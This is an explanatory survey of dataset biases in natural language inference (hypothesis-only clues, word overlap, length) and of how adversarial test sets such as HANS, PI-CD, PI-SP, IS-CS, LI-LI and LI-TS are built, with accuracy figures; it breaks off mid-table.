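# Adversarial test suites for natural language inference and the difficulty of removing several biases at once

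## What is natural language inference, and what is a dataset bias?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are logically related. A system takes the premise as given and labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. Older papers call the task recognizing textual entailment. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the task is attractive because it isolates the problem of meaning. A system has to handle quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity, but little else.

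*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates the labels with a single hypothesis, "Two children are swimming in the pool."

- After the premise "Two boys are swimming in the pool", the label is entailment.
- After "Two girls are playing basketball", it is neutral.
- After "Two women are swimming in the pool", it is contradiction, on the understanding that both sentences describe the same scene.

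On the standard datasets, a very simple program can choose the correct label far more often than chance without reading the premise. This should be impossible, because the same hypothesis can have different labels depending on the premise.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) because earlier collections were too small to train neural networks. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the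 true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

The result was 570,152 sentence pairs, spread evenly over the labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each added a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases.

Williams and her co-authors used the same method to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from 387 workers. Its premises come from ten genres of English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has two test sets, "matched" for those genres and "mismatched" for the other five.

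In both projects the worker knew the label before writing the sentence. This kept the labels balanced and mostly correct, but any habit a worker had for writing false sentences ended up in the data. Someone who has to write one false caption after another soon learns that using *no* or *nobody* is enough.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called such patterns annotation artifacts. They found that negation words were concentrated in contradictions. Neutral hypotheses were disproportionately likely to contain *because*, purpose clauses and adjectives such as *tall* and *sad*, which are all easy ways to add something the premise doesn't specify. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words like *animal* and *instrument*. The word *cat* was associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed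 dogs. Some of these habits may come from the annotators' instructions, whose one worked example contains *animals*, *outdoors* and a purpose clause.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how far a single word gives the label away with a conditional probability:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

With three balanced labels, an uninformative word scores about one third for each. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) analyses a portion of SNLI in which *Nobody* scores 0.93 for contradiction, *sleeping* 0.84 for contradiction and *vacation* 0.94 for neutral. None of these words is common. *Nobody* occurs 592 times in roughly 134,000 training pairs, so a classifier needs many such words before they help it much.

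### Guessing the label without the premise

In 2018, three groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone and compared their accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label.

| Work | Classifier | Dataset | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText (words and word pairs) | SNLI | 67.0 | 34.3 |
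| | | MNLI matched | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| | | MNLI mismatched | 52.3 | 35.2 |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent (neural sentence encoder) | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| | | MNLI matched | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| | | MNLI mismatched | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes (single words) | SNLI | 63.3 | 34.3 |

These numbers make older results look less impressive. The best simple classifier in the original SNLI paper scored 78.2%, which is 44 points above the majority baseline but only nine points above Poliak's model, which was not given the premise.

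Bias also comes from sources other than crowd writing. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. On one of them, whose hypotheses came from templates, the model reached 86.6% accuracy, better than any published system that used both sentences. Neither Poliak nor Tsuchiya beat the baseline on SICK, a smaller dataset whose sentences came from hand-written rules. This is weaker evidence that SICK is unbiased than it seems, because more than half of its labels are neutral and Tsuchiya's classifier answered "neutral" almost every time.

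A low score from a hypothesis-only model does not prove that a dataset is free of bias. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a model that received the hypothesis and one word of the premise, and solved 15% of the SNLI items on which hypothesis-only models had failed.

Stronger networks get somewhat higher accuracy from the hypothesis alone. Two of these networks, BERT and RoBERTa, recur throughout this research. Google pretrained BERT on a large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on a particular task such as MNLI. Facebook's RoBERTa keeps BERT's design and adds more pretraining. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), a hypothesis-only RoBERTa reached 60.4% on mismatched MNLI. On SNLI, hypothesis-only RoBERTa gets about 70%, not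 far above the 63.3% that Tsuchiya got from counting single words, so most of the signal seems to lie in the vocabulary.

Large language models such as GPT-4 can generate text by following written instructions, without fine-tuning for the task. Proebsting and Poliak gave three of them the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Labels were easier to guess from the models' hypotheses than from the human ones, with a hypothesis-only BERT scoring between 86% and 96% on the new datasets, against 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 often contradicted captions in the same way, and the training set built from its hypotheses contains the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Because the models had learned from human writing and sometimes copied words from the prompt, these results are not independent evidence about crowd workers. They do suggest that writing sentences to fit a label leaves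 traces, whether a person or a model writes them.

### Overlap and length

Annotation artifacts are one kind of dataset bias, which is any superficial feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being a reason for it. ("Bias" here does not mean social prejudice, though SNLI contains some of that too.) A dataset can be biased even if every example is labeled correctly. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the caption about the dogs, and the bias becomes visible only when one counts labels over thousands of pairs.

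One broad kind of bias comes from clues in the hypothesis alone, and another comes from the overlap between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, start with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." The right label is entailment, and a model can predict it just because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge," the same rule would still predict entailment, which would be wrong.

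In MNLI's training data, McCoy and his co-authors counted 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops. A model could treat these as a special case about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

Sentence length is the remaining broad kind of bias. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral. Length is a much weaker clue in MNLI, where Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on only sentence lengths and got 41.3% accuracy, about six points above the majority baseline. Length can also distract a model when it carries no information. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) tests for this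 by appending "and true is true" five times to the premise.

These kinds of bias are not independent. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that crowd workers produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. A hypothesis made this way is short and shares all its words with the premise, so the habit would create both a length bias and a word-overlap bias. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

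### A bias in the data and a shortcut in the model

A dataset can contain a bias that a given model ignores. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word *shortcut* for a decision rule that a model actually follows and that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance accuracy when the positions changed.

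In-distribution accuracy in NLI is accuracy on test data that researchers collected in the same way as the training data. It cannot expose a model's reliance on a shortcut, because a bias in the training set is also present in the test set, where the shortcut still gives correct answers. An adversarial test set consists of items on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built from sentence templates, tests for reliance on word overlap.

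Models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy can score very differently on an adversarial test set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on HANS items whose hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer visited the doctor". The hypothesis does not follow, but the worst model labelled every one of these items "entailment". The best model got 66.2% of them right, with chance at 50%. All 100 models had the same training data, with the same bias, so the differences in how much they relied on the shortcut came from the random starting weights and the order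 of the examples.

Researchers disagree more about how much models rely on clues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard items, which later became the test set PI-CD. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. Tsuchiya blanked out every word of the premises, and two trained networks still got 66.0% and 56.7% of the easy items right.

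That experiment shows what a network relies on when it has no premise, but it doesn't settle what the network does when the premise is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI items that a model could solve from superficial clues, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the new one puts her on the ox in the Sahara.

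A RoBERTa model that scored 91% on the ordinary test set scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% on the change from neutral to entailment. Its average of about 73% is well below 91% but far above what a model would get by reading only the hypothesis, because the old clues in the hypothesis now suggest the wrong label. So RoBERTa does use the premise, but the clues still mislead it some of the time.

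The same caution applies to newer systems. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* that a classifier given only the hypothesis still gets 54.3% on MNLI, yet the eight large language models they tested scored 93% to 98% on new items written to avoid the familiar clues.

### From one bias to several

When a model follows a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to train against it, for instance by giving less weight to the examples the shortcut solves. Most work before 2020 did this for one or a few known biases. In preliminary trials, Liu and colleagues noticed that such methods could raise a model's score on the matching adversarial test set but lower it on others. They therefore combined existing adversarial test sets, including PI-CD and HANS, into a single suite to test whether a fix for one bias makes a model more robust in general.

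## How are tests for hypothesis clues and word overlap built?

Four of the seven columns in the Liu suite test for clues in the hypothesis or in the words the two sentences share. Researchers built three of them by selecting items from SNLI or MNLI. The fourth, IS-SD (the suite's name for HANS), consists of newly written sentences.

| Test set | Origin of the items | Condition for including an item | Labels | Items |
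|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | SNLI test set | A classifier that reads only the hypothesis gets it wrong | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | about 3,200 |
| PI-SP | MNLI mismatched development set | All the telltale phrases in the hypothesis suggest a wrong label | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 371 |
| IS-SD (HANS) | New sentences from templates | Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | Entailment, non-entailment | 30,000 |
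| IS-CS | MNLI | A classifier that ignores word order is confidently wrong | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | about 650 |

(A development set is labelled data that researchers hold back from training and use for checking models.)

### PI-CD: items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong

PI-CD is the hard subset of SNLI's test set that Gururangan and colleagues identified. It contains the items, about a third of the set, that fastText misclassified after training on hypotheses alone. The models under test also receive the premises.

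One SNLI example pairs the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The label is contradiction, which is easy to see from the premise. According to *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a BERT model given only the hypothesis predicts "entailment". PI-CD collects examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, using fastText instead of BERT.

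PI-CD includes an item whenever fastText's most probable label is wrong, whether that label had a probability of 0.9 or all three labels had probabilities of about a third. Some of the hypotheses are therefore misleading, while others contain no useful clue.

Gururangan and his co-authors also warned that the hard items can contain new clues. For example, removing the contradictions that contain *no* leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction. They suggested that balancing each clue across the labels might be better than throwing out the easy items, which also teach a model useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

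### PI-SP: items that go against surface patterns

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) listed the clues in hypotheses that a classifier could use. They searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, allowing a few other words in between, and calculated how often each pattern occurred with each label. Poliak and colleagues had calculated the same conditional probability for single words. A pattern was listed if it occurred in at least 50 training items and one label's share was above 0.8 for SNLI or 0.7 for MNLI, where the patterns are weaker. In MNLI, 92.4% of hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions, and 81.4% of those with "They wanted to" are neutral.

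These patterns account for most of what a hypothesis-only classifier can learn. With a looser threshold of 0.5, a classifier given only these patterns scored 52.9% on mismatched MNLI, about the same as fastText.

The next step was to sort MNLI's mismatched development set. An item is hard if its hypothesis contains at least one listed pattern and all of its patterns suggest a wrong label, and easy if they all suggest the right one. Items with conflicting patterns or no patterns belong to neither group. Of the roughly 9,800 items, 1,085 are easy and 371 are hard, and the hard ones make up PI-SP.

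In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with an item from SNLI. The premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat while people watch. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." In the training data, *no* is associated with contradiction (82.7%) and *his way* with neutral (82.4%), but the official label is entailment, so the item counts as hard.

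That label is doubtful. A bare-chested man may well have chest hair, so "neutral" would be a reasonable answer. More generally, clues and labels sometimes disagree because the label is wrong, so selecting items on which they disagree should produce a higher share of mislabelled items than the original dataset has.

This makes it unclear why PI-SP items are harder than PI-CD items. When *HypoNLI* applied both methods to SNLI, RoBERTa scored 82.7% on the items that fastText had missed (PI-CD) and 75.8% on the items that went against the patterns (PI-SP). The patterns may be more misleading, or more of the PI-SP labels may be wrong.

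PI-SP does have an advantage for the suite's main experiments, because its patterns come from MNLI, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues trained their models. PI-CD's items come from SNLI, where many of the strongest clues, such as *outdoors* and *sleeping*, reflect the photo captions. A model trained only on MNLI had less opportunity to learn those clues, so PI-CD is a less direct test of what it learned.

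### IS-SD: sentences written to break three rules

For HANS, McCoy and colleagues did not use a classifier to find difficult items. They began with three rules that a model might have learned and wrote sentences on which each rule fails:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, as a grammarian would divide the sentence.

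The rules are nested because a complete clause is also an unbroken string of words, and an unbroken string consists of words from the premise. To keep the tests separate, McCoy and his co-authors made sure items for a broader rule did not also fall under a narrower one. All three rules work well on MNLI's training data, where 1,274 examples support the subsequence rule and 72 contradict it. For the constituent rule, the counts are 1,004 and 58.

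Each rule has ten templates, five in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template builds the premise from a noun, a preposition, another noun and a verb, and uses the second noun and the verb as the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" is paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran", which does not follow. A program generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in total, half of them entailments.

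The table gives an example of each kind, with the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

| Rule | Entailment item | BERT (%) | Non-entailment item | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95 | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99 | The judges heard the actors resigned. → The judges heard the actors. | 4 |
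| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | 98 | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16 |

The same model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time, as a model following the rules would. Its average over the six groups is about 55%, close to the 50% that a program would get by always answering "entailment". A single overall score for HANS therefore leaves out most of what the test can show.

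Because the items come from templates, researchers can also see which sentence structures a model gets wrong. BERT correctly answered 39% of the items whose premise joins two nouns with *and*, such as the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none of the passive items right, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers".

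McCoy and his co-authors ruled out several other explanations for such failures. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" as nonsense. Some items depend on knowing that a verb can take a clause as its object. For example, if "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", the doctor need not believe the lawyer. For these items, they used only verbs that appear in each relevant construction at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

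HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but a reader would normally assume not. A model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment".

The sentences are also somewhat difficult for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels (75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment), whereas BERT's errors were almost all on one label, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain BERT's errors.

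### IS-CS: items whose words suggest the wrong label

HANS covers only the constructions that its designers thought of. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, looked for existing items that a model cannot solve without considering how the sentences combine their words. Models can solve many items from the words alone. When they trained ESIM, a strong network of the time, on SNLI with the words of every sentence shuffled, it scored 86.8% on normal sentences, compared with 88.2% after ordinary training.

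To find the other items, they first trained a softmax regression, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature of an item and converts the totals into probabilities. The features were:

- each content word (noun, verb, adjective or adverb) in the premise;
- each content word in the hypothesis;
- each pair of content words with one from the premise and one from the hypothesis.

For an item x, the probability of a label c is

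p(c | x) = exp(w_c · v) / Σ exp(w_k · v)

where v is a list of ones and zeros recording which features the item has, w_c holds the weights for label c, and the sum runs over all three labels k. The item's *lexically misleading score* is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any wrong label:

LMS(x) = max p(c | x), over every c except the correct label

Nie and colleagues kept the items with a score of at least 0.7. Suppose the correct label is entailment, and the classifier assigns 0.75 to contradiction, 0.15 to entailment and 0.10 to neutral. The score is 0.75, so the item stays. If the classifier assigns 0.45 to contradiction, 0.35 to entailment and 0.20 to neutral, it is still wrong, but the score is only 0.45, so the item is excluded. When the probabilities are this close, the classifier may not have learned the words well enough. If it has learned them and still assigns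 a high probability to a wrong label, the item more probably depends on how the words fit together.

In one of the selected SNLI items, the key words are *sitting* and *not standing*. They describe the same state, but the word *not* and the pairing of *sitting* with *standing* both lead the classifier to wrongly answer "contradiction".

Raising the threshold selects fewer items, but they are more misleading. SNLI's development set has 999 items with a score of at least 0.7 and only 148 with at least 0.95. The Liu suite uses the 0.7 threshold, and its IS-CS items appear to come from MNLI, since there are about 650 of them.

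To check the selection, Nie and his co-authors built a version of ESIM that could not use word order. It scored 69.8% on the whole mismatched development set but 32.3% on the selected items, slightly below the score from always giving the most frequent label. The ordinary ESIM fell from 76.2% to 48.3%. Some of the drop for the version without word order follows from the selection method, because items that one word-based classifier gets wrong tend to be hard for others. The 16-point gap between the two versions on the selected items is better evidence that word order matters there.

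The results also support the suspicion about wrong labels. Nie and his co-authors estimated human accuracy by comparing one annotator's label with the official one. Agreement fell from 89.3% on the whole mismatched set to 84.5% on the selected items, and from 88.3% to 80.8% on SNLI. They acknowledged the noise and wrote that they did not want the selection to become a competitive benchmark. The selection later became one of the seven columns in the Liu suite.

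### Selecting items or writing new ones

Selecting existing items takes little effort and yields sentences as varied as those in the original dataset. But it only ensures that a particular weak classifier fails on them. One item may depend on word order and the next on general knowledge, so a low score does not show which ability a model lacks. Selection can also change the balance of labels. In SNLI's development set, the most frequent label covers 34% of all items but 43% of those with a misleading score of at least 0.7.

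Templates let researchers control the vocabulary, grammar and balance of labels, and they make errors easier to interpret. But each template tests very little, as Nie and his co-authors demonstrated with two test sets they generated by rule. For one, they swapped the subject and object of an SNLI premise to create a contradiction. For the other, they attached an adjective to one noun in the premise and to a different noun in the hypothesis, which makes the pair neutral.

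ESIM correctly labeled only 2.1% of the swapped items and 4.8% of the adjective items. After training with additional swapped examples, it correctly labeled 99.1% of the swapped items but still only 6.5% of the adjective items. It also labeled 26.9% of the adjective items as contradictions, up from 9.6%. After training with additional adjective examples instead, it scored 99.6% on the adjective items and 1.0% on the swapped ones. A model can therefore score well on a template test just by learning the template.

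An item written to test a particular skill may also turn out not to require it. "We can't not go to sleep" entails "We have to go to sleep", and the pair looks like a test of double negation, but its misleading score is only 0.24. Neither wrong label can have a higher probability than that, so the word-based classifier must have given the right label a probability of at least 0.52.

### What a hypothesis-only classifier can prove

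PI-CD and PI-SP both start from clues in the hypothesis. An item that escapes these clues may still contain others, and *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* makes the point with an artificial dataset. Each premise begins with one of three code words (A, C or E), and each hypothesis begins with another (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
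|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so no code word predicts the label by itself. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, a classifier given only one sentence cannot do better than chance, but one given both sentences can label every item correctly without understanding English.

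Real data contain weaker versions of this. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a BERT model's accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. The boy on the pole is one of the items the model got right only with the added noun, *camera*, which led it to the correct answer, "contradiction". In several of the most similar training examples, the premise has a child smiling at a camera and the hypothesis has a child crying, so *camera* probably works as a substitute for *smiling*.

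IS-CS offers some protection against this kind of clue, because its classifier uses pairs of words from the two sentences, such as *camera* with *crying*. PI-CD and PI-SP offer none. Each of the three selections excludes only what its own classifier or list of patterns could detect, so none protects against every clue.

Conversely, the existence of a clue does not show that a model relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger provide evidence of this. When they edited premises to change the correct label, RoBERTa usually changed its answer correctly. A fastText classifier given both sentences got only 16% of the edited items right, which suggests that the new premises had not introduced another easy clue. RoBERTa did poorly on the change from neutral to entailment, with 21 correct answers, but each of the six label changes had only 50 items.

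Hand-editing limits the size of such a test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the editing by replacing the premise with one from a randomly chosen item. They used only items the model had originally labelled "entailment" or "contradiction". With an unrelated premise, the right answer is almost always "neutral", which they confirmed by checking 50 MNLI pairs by hand. A model that keeps its old answer is therefore probably ignoring the premise.

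When trained on MNLI, RoBERTa-base, the model that Srikanth and Rudinger had used, changed its answer 73.4% of the time. Across twelve models trained on MNLI, the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%, though the model with the lowest rate had learned MNLI poorly. Models trained on WANLI, a later dataset with the same three labels, changed their answers at least 97.8% of the time. The best hypothesis-only classifier beats the majority baseline by 7.4 points on WANLI, compared with 26 points on MNLI. Elazar and colleagues concluded that whether a model ignores the premise depends mainly on the data.

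But clues in the data do not always have this effect. On reading-comprehension datasets that include questions the passage does not answer, classifiers that saw only part of the input also did very well. Yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the passage no longer matched the question. To find out whether a model uses a clue, one has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this principle to models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, by moving one cue in the record of the agent's work while leaving the error in place.

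The random-premise test does not work on SNLI, because two photo captions often seem to describe the same person, and "neutral" was the right answer for only 70% of the pairs that Elazar et al. checked. The test also cannot detect the word-overlap shortcut that HANS was built to expose. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap would change its answer and appear to use the premise's meaning.

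## How are the logical-inference and stress tests built?

For the other three columns of the Liu suite, researchers altered existing sentences by rule. LI-LI replaces one word with a related word, LI-TS swaps the premise and the hypothesis, and ST (the stress tests) adds irrelevant words or a spelling mistake. Each alteration is meant to determine the new label, but some do so more reliably than others.

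### LI-LI: one word replaced by a related word

Most LI-LI items come from *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018). They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word to make each hypothesis. A synonym or a more general word produces an entailment, while an antonym or a mutually exclusive alternative produces a contradiction:

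- "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy."
- "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar."

The contradiction depends on SNLI's same-scene convention and on the assumption that the premise mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene. Without that assumption, the man could be holding both instruments.

Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model trained on SNLI cannot fail just because a word is new. Glockner and his co-authors discarded sentences in which the replacement word formed a rare pair with its neighbour, as when *Syria* replaces *Jordan* in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers then checked each remaining item. The final set has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral items. People find it easier than SNLI's own test set, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1%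 compared with 87.7%.

It was much harder for the neural networks of the time:

| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI test set (%) | New test set (%) | New test set, with MNLI added to training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |

A simple program with no training on NLI scored 85.8% by looking up the two differing words in WordNet, a database of word relations such as synonyms and antonyms. The networks therefore failed mainly because they lacked information about how the words were related.

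The models had learned what they knew from individual word pairs. ESIM scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, but 21.0% on ordinals such as *fifth* and *16th*. Its accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that had never appeared in a training contradiction, 70.6% on pairs with one to four such examples, and 98.5% on pairs with a hundred or more.

All three networks without WordNet scored at least 86% on synonyms, but this is weak evidence that they recognized the synonyms. The two sentences in each item share every word except one, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap would also get these items right.

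The rest of LI-LI comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues. Their program replaced one word in each sentence it took from MNLI's development sets with its WordNet antonym, and labelled each pair of original and altered sentences a contradiction. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story." This produced 1,561 pairs from the matched set and 1,734 from the mismatched set.

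An antonym does not always create a contradiction, and in a sample of 100 items, at least two of three annotators confirmed the label for only 86%. But doubtful labels cannot explain the results of the six models tested, which scored between 3.6% and 36.4%. Most of their errors were "entailment" predictions, as expected if the models relied on word overlap.

Liu and colleagues merged the two collections into a test of about 9,900 items, which matches the combined size of Glockner's set and the mismatched antonyms. About 90% of the items are contradictions, so a model could score about 90% by always answering "contradiction", while a model that relied on word overlap would score very badly. Glockner's vocabulary precaution applies only to models trained on SNLI, but Liu and colleagues trained theirs mainly on MNLI.

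### LI-TS: premise and hypothesis swapped

To build LI-TS, Liu and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis of every item in MNLI's mismatched development set. Contradictions keep their label, and all other items are relabelled "not contradiction". The reasoning is as follows, where P is the original premise and H is the original hypothesis.

If P contradicts H, then H is false whenever P is true (P → ¬H). This is logically equivalent to H → ¬P, so H also contradicts P.

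**Entailment.** If P entails H and P could be true, the swapped pair is not a contradiction. If H contradicted P, P would imply its own negation and could never be true. The swapped pair may be neutral. For example, "Two people are surfing in the ocean" entails "There are people outside", but not the other way round. If the sentences are paraphrases, the swapped pair is still an entailment.

Swapping P and H in a neutral pair cannot produce a contradiction, because if H contradicted P, P would also contradict H. But the swapped pair may be an entailment. For example, swapping the neutral pair "I bought books" (P) and "I bought 5 books" (H) produces an entailment, because anyone who bought 5 books bought books.

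The last example comes from *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* by Wang, Sun and Xing (2018). They nevertheless assumed that neutral pairs usually stay neutral when swapped, because most of their models lost similar amounts of accuracy on swapped neutral and swapped contradictory pairs. This evidence is weak, since changed labels and model mistakes both lower accuracy. In *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, Minervini and Riedel (2018) proposed the weaker rule that a swapped neutral pair is not a contradiction. The Liu suite follows this safer rule.

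Crowd workers wrote only the hypotheses, so swapping the premise and hypothesis puts a sentence without the workers' writing habits in the hypothesis position. The clues a model learned from hypotheses then no longer help it. When Wang and colleagues swapped the sentences, ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 86.1% to 70.1%, and KIM's fell from 84.5% to 79.6%.

Wang and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in entailment pairs but scored them against the old label, so a model that distinguishes the two directions should score much lower on the swapped pairs. ESIM's score fell from 88.4% to 32.4%. But a model that Minervini and Riedel had trained to follow logical rules stayed at about 86%, so it usually answered "entailment" in both directions. None of their rules forbids this, and LI-TS cannot detect it because it accepts both "entailment" and "neutral" for these items.

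One can also test whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other, without using the correct labels. Using sentences from SNLI's training set, Minervini and Riedel found that ESIM changed 9.8% of its contradiction labels when the two sentences in a pair were swapped, and Decomposable Attention changed 16.7%. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) reports a figure of about 60% for a BERT model, though training on more labelled examples reduced such inconsistencies.

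The logic holds only if both sentences are about the same people and events, whichever comes first, and annotators do not always read them that way. Suppose the premise is "A man is folding a tortilla" and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep." *The man* refers back to the premise, so the pair is a contradiction. After the swap, a reader could easily take "A man is folding a tortilla" to introduce somebody else. "Neutral" would then be a reasonable answer, but LI-TS would count it as wrong.

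Annotators differ on such cases. *NeuralLog* (2021) notes that SICK labels "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla" as neutral, but "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction. Either label makes sense, depending on whether the two sentences are about the same man. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that SICK's annotators also labelled some pairs as contradictions in one order but not the other, without realizing it. Large language models did the same for about a tenth of the contradictions in a set of mathematical sentences.

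Minervini and Riedel avoided this problem in their test sets by labelling the swapped pairs by hand, whereas LI-TS, which has 9,800 items, relies on the rule.

### ST: irrelevant words and spelling mistakes

Naik and colleagues examined 100 errors that a leading model made on MNLI. They attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation and smaller shares to antonyms, numbers, length and bad grammar. They then built a test for each problem. The antonym test became part of LI-LI, and four others make up ST. Liu and colleagues left out the numerical test.

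Three of the four ST tests add a tautology, a statement that is always true. Joining a tautology to a sentence with *and* does not change the sentence's truth value (P ∧ True = P), so the label should stay the same. The table gives the range of accuracy for six models, which scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on the unaltered items of the matched development set.

| Test | Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
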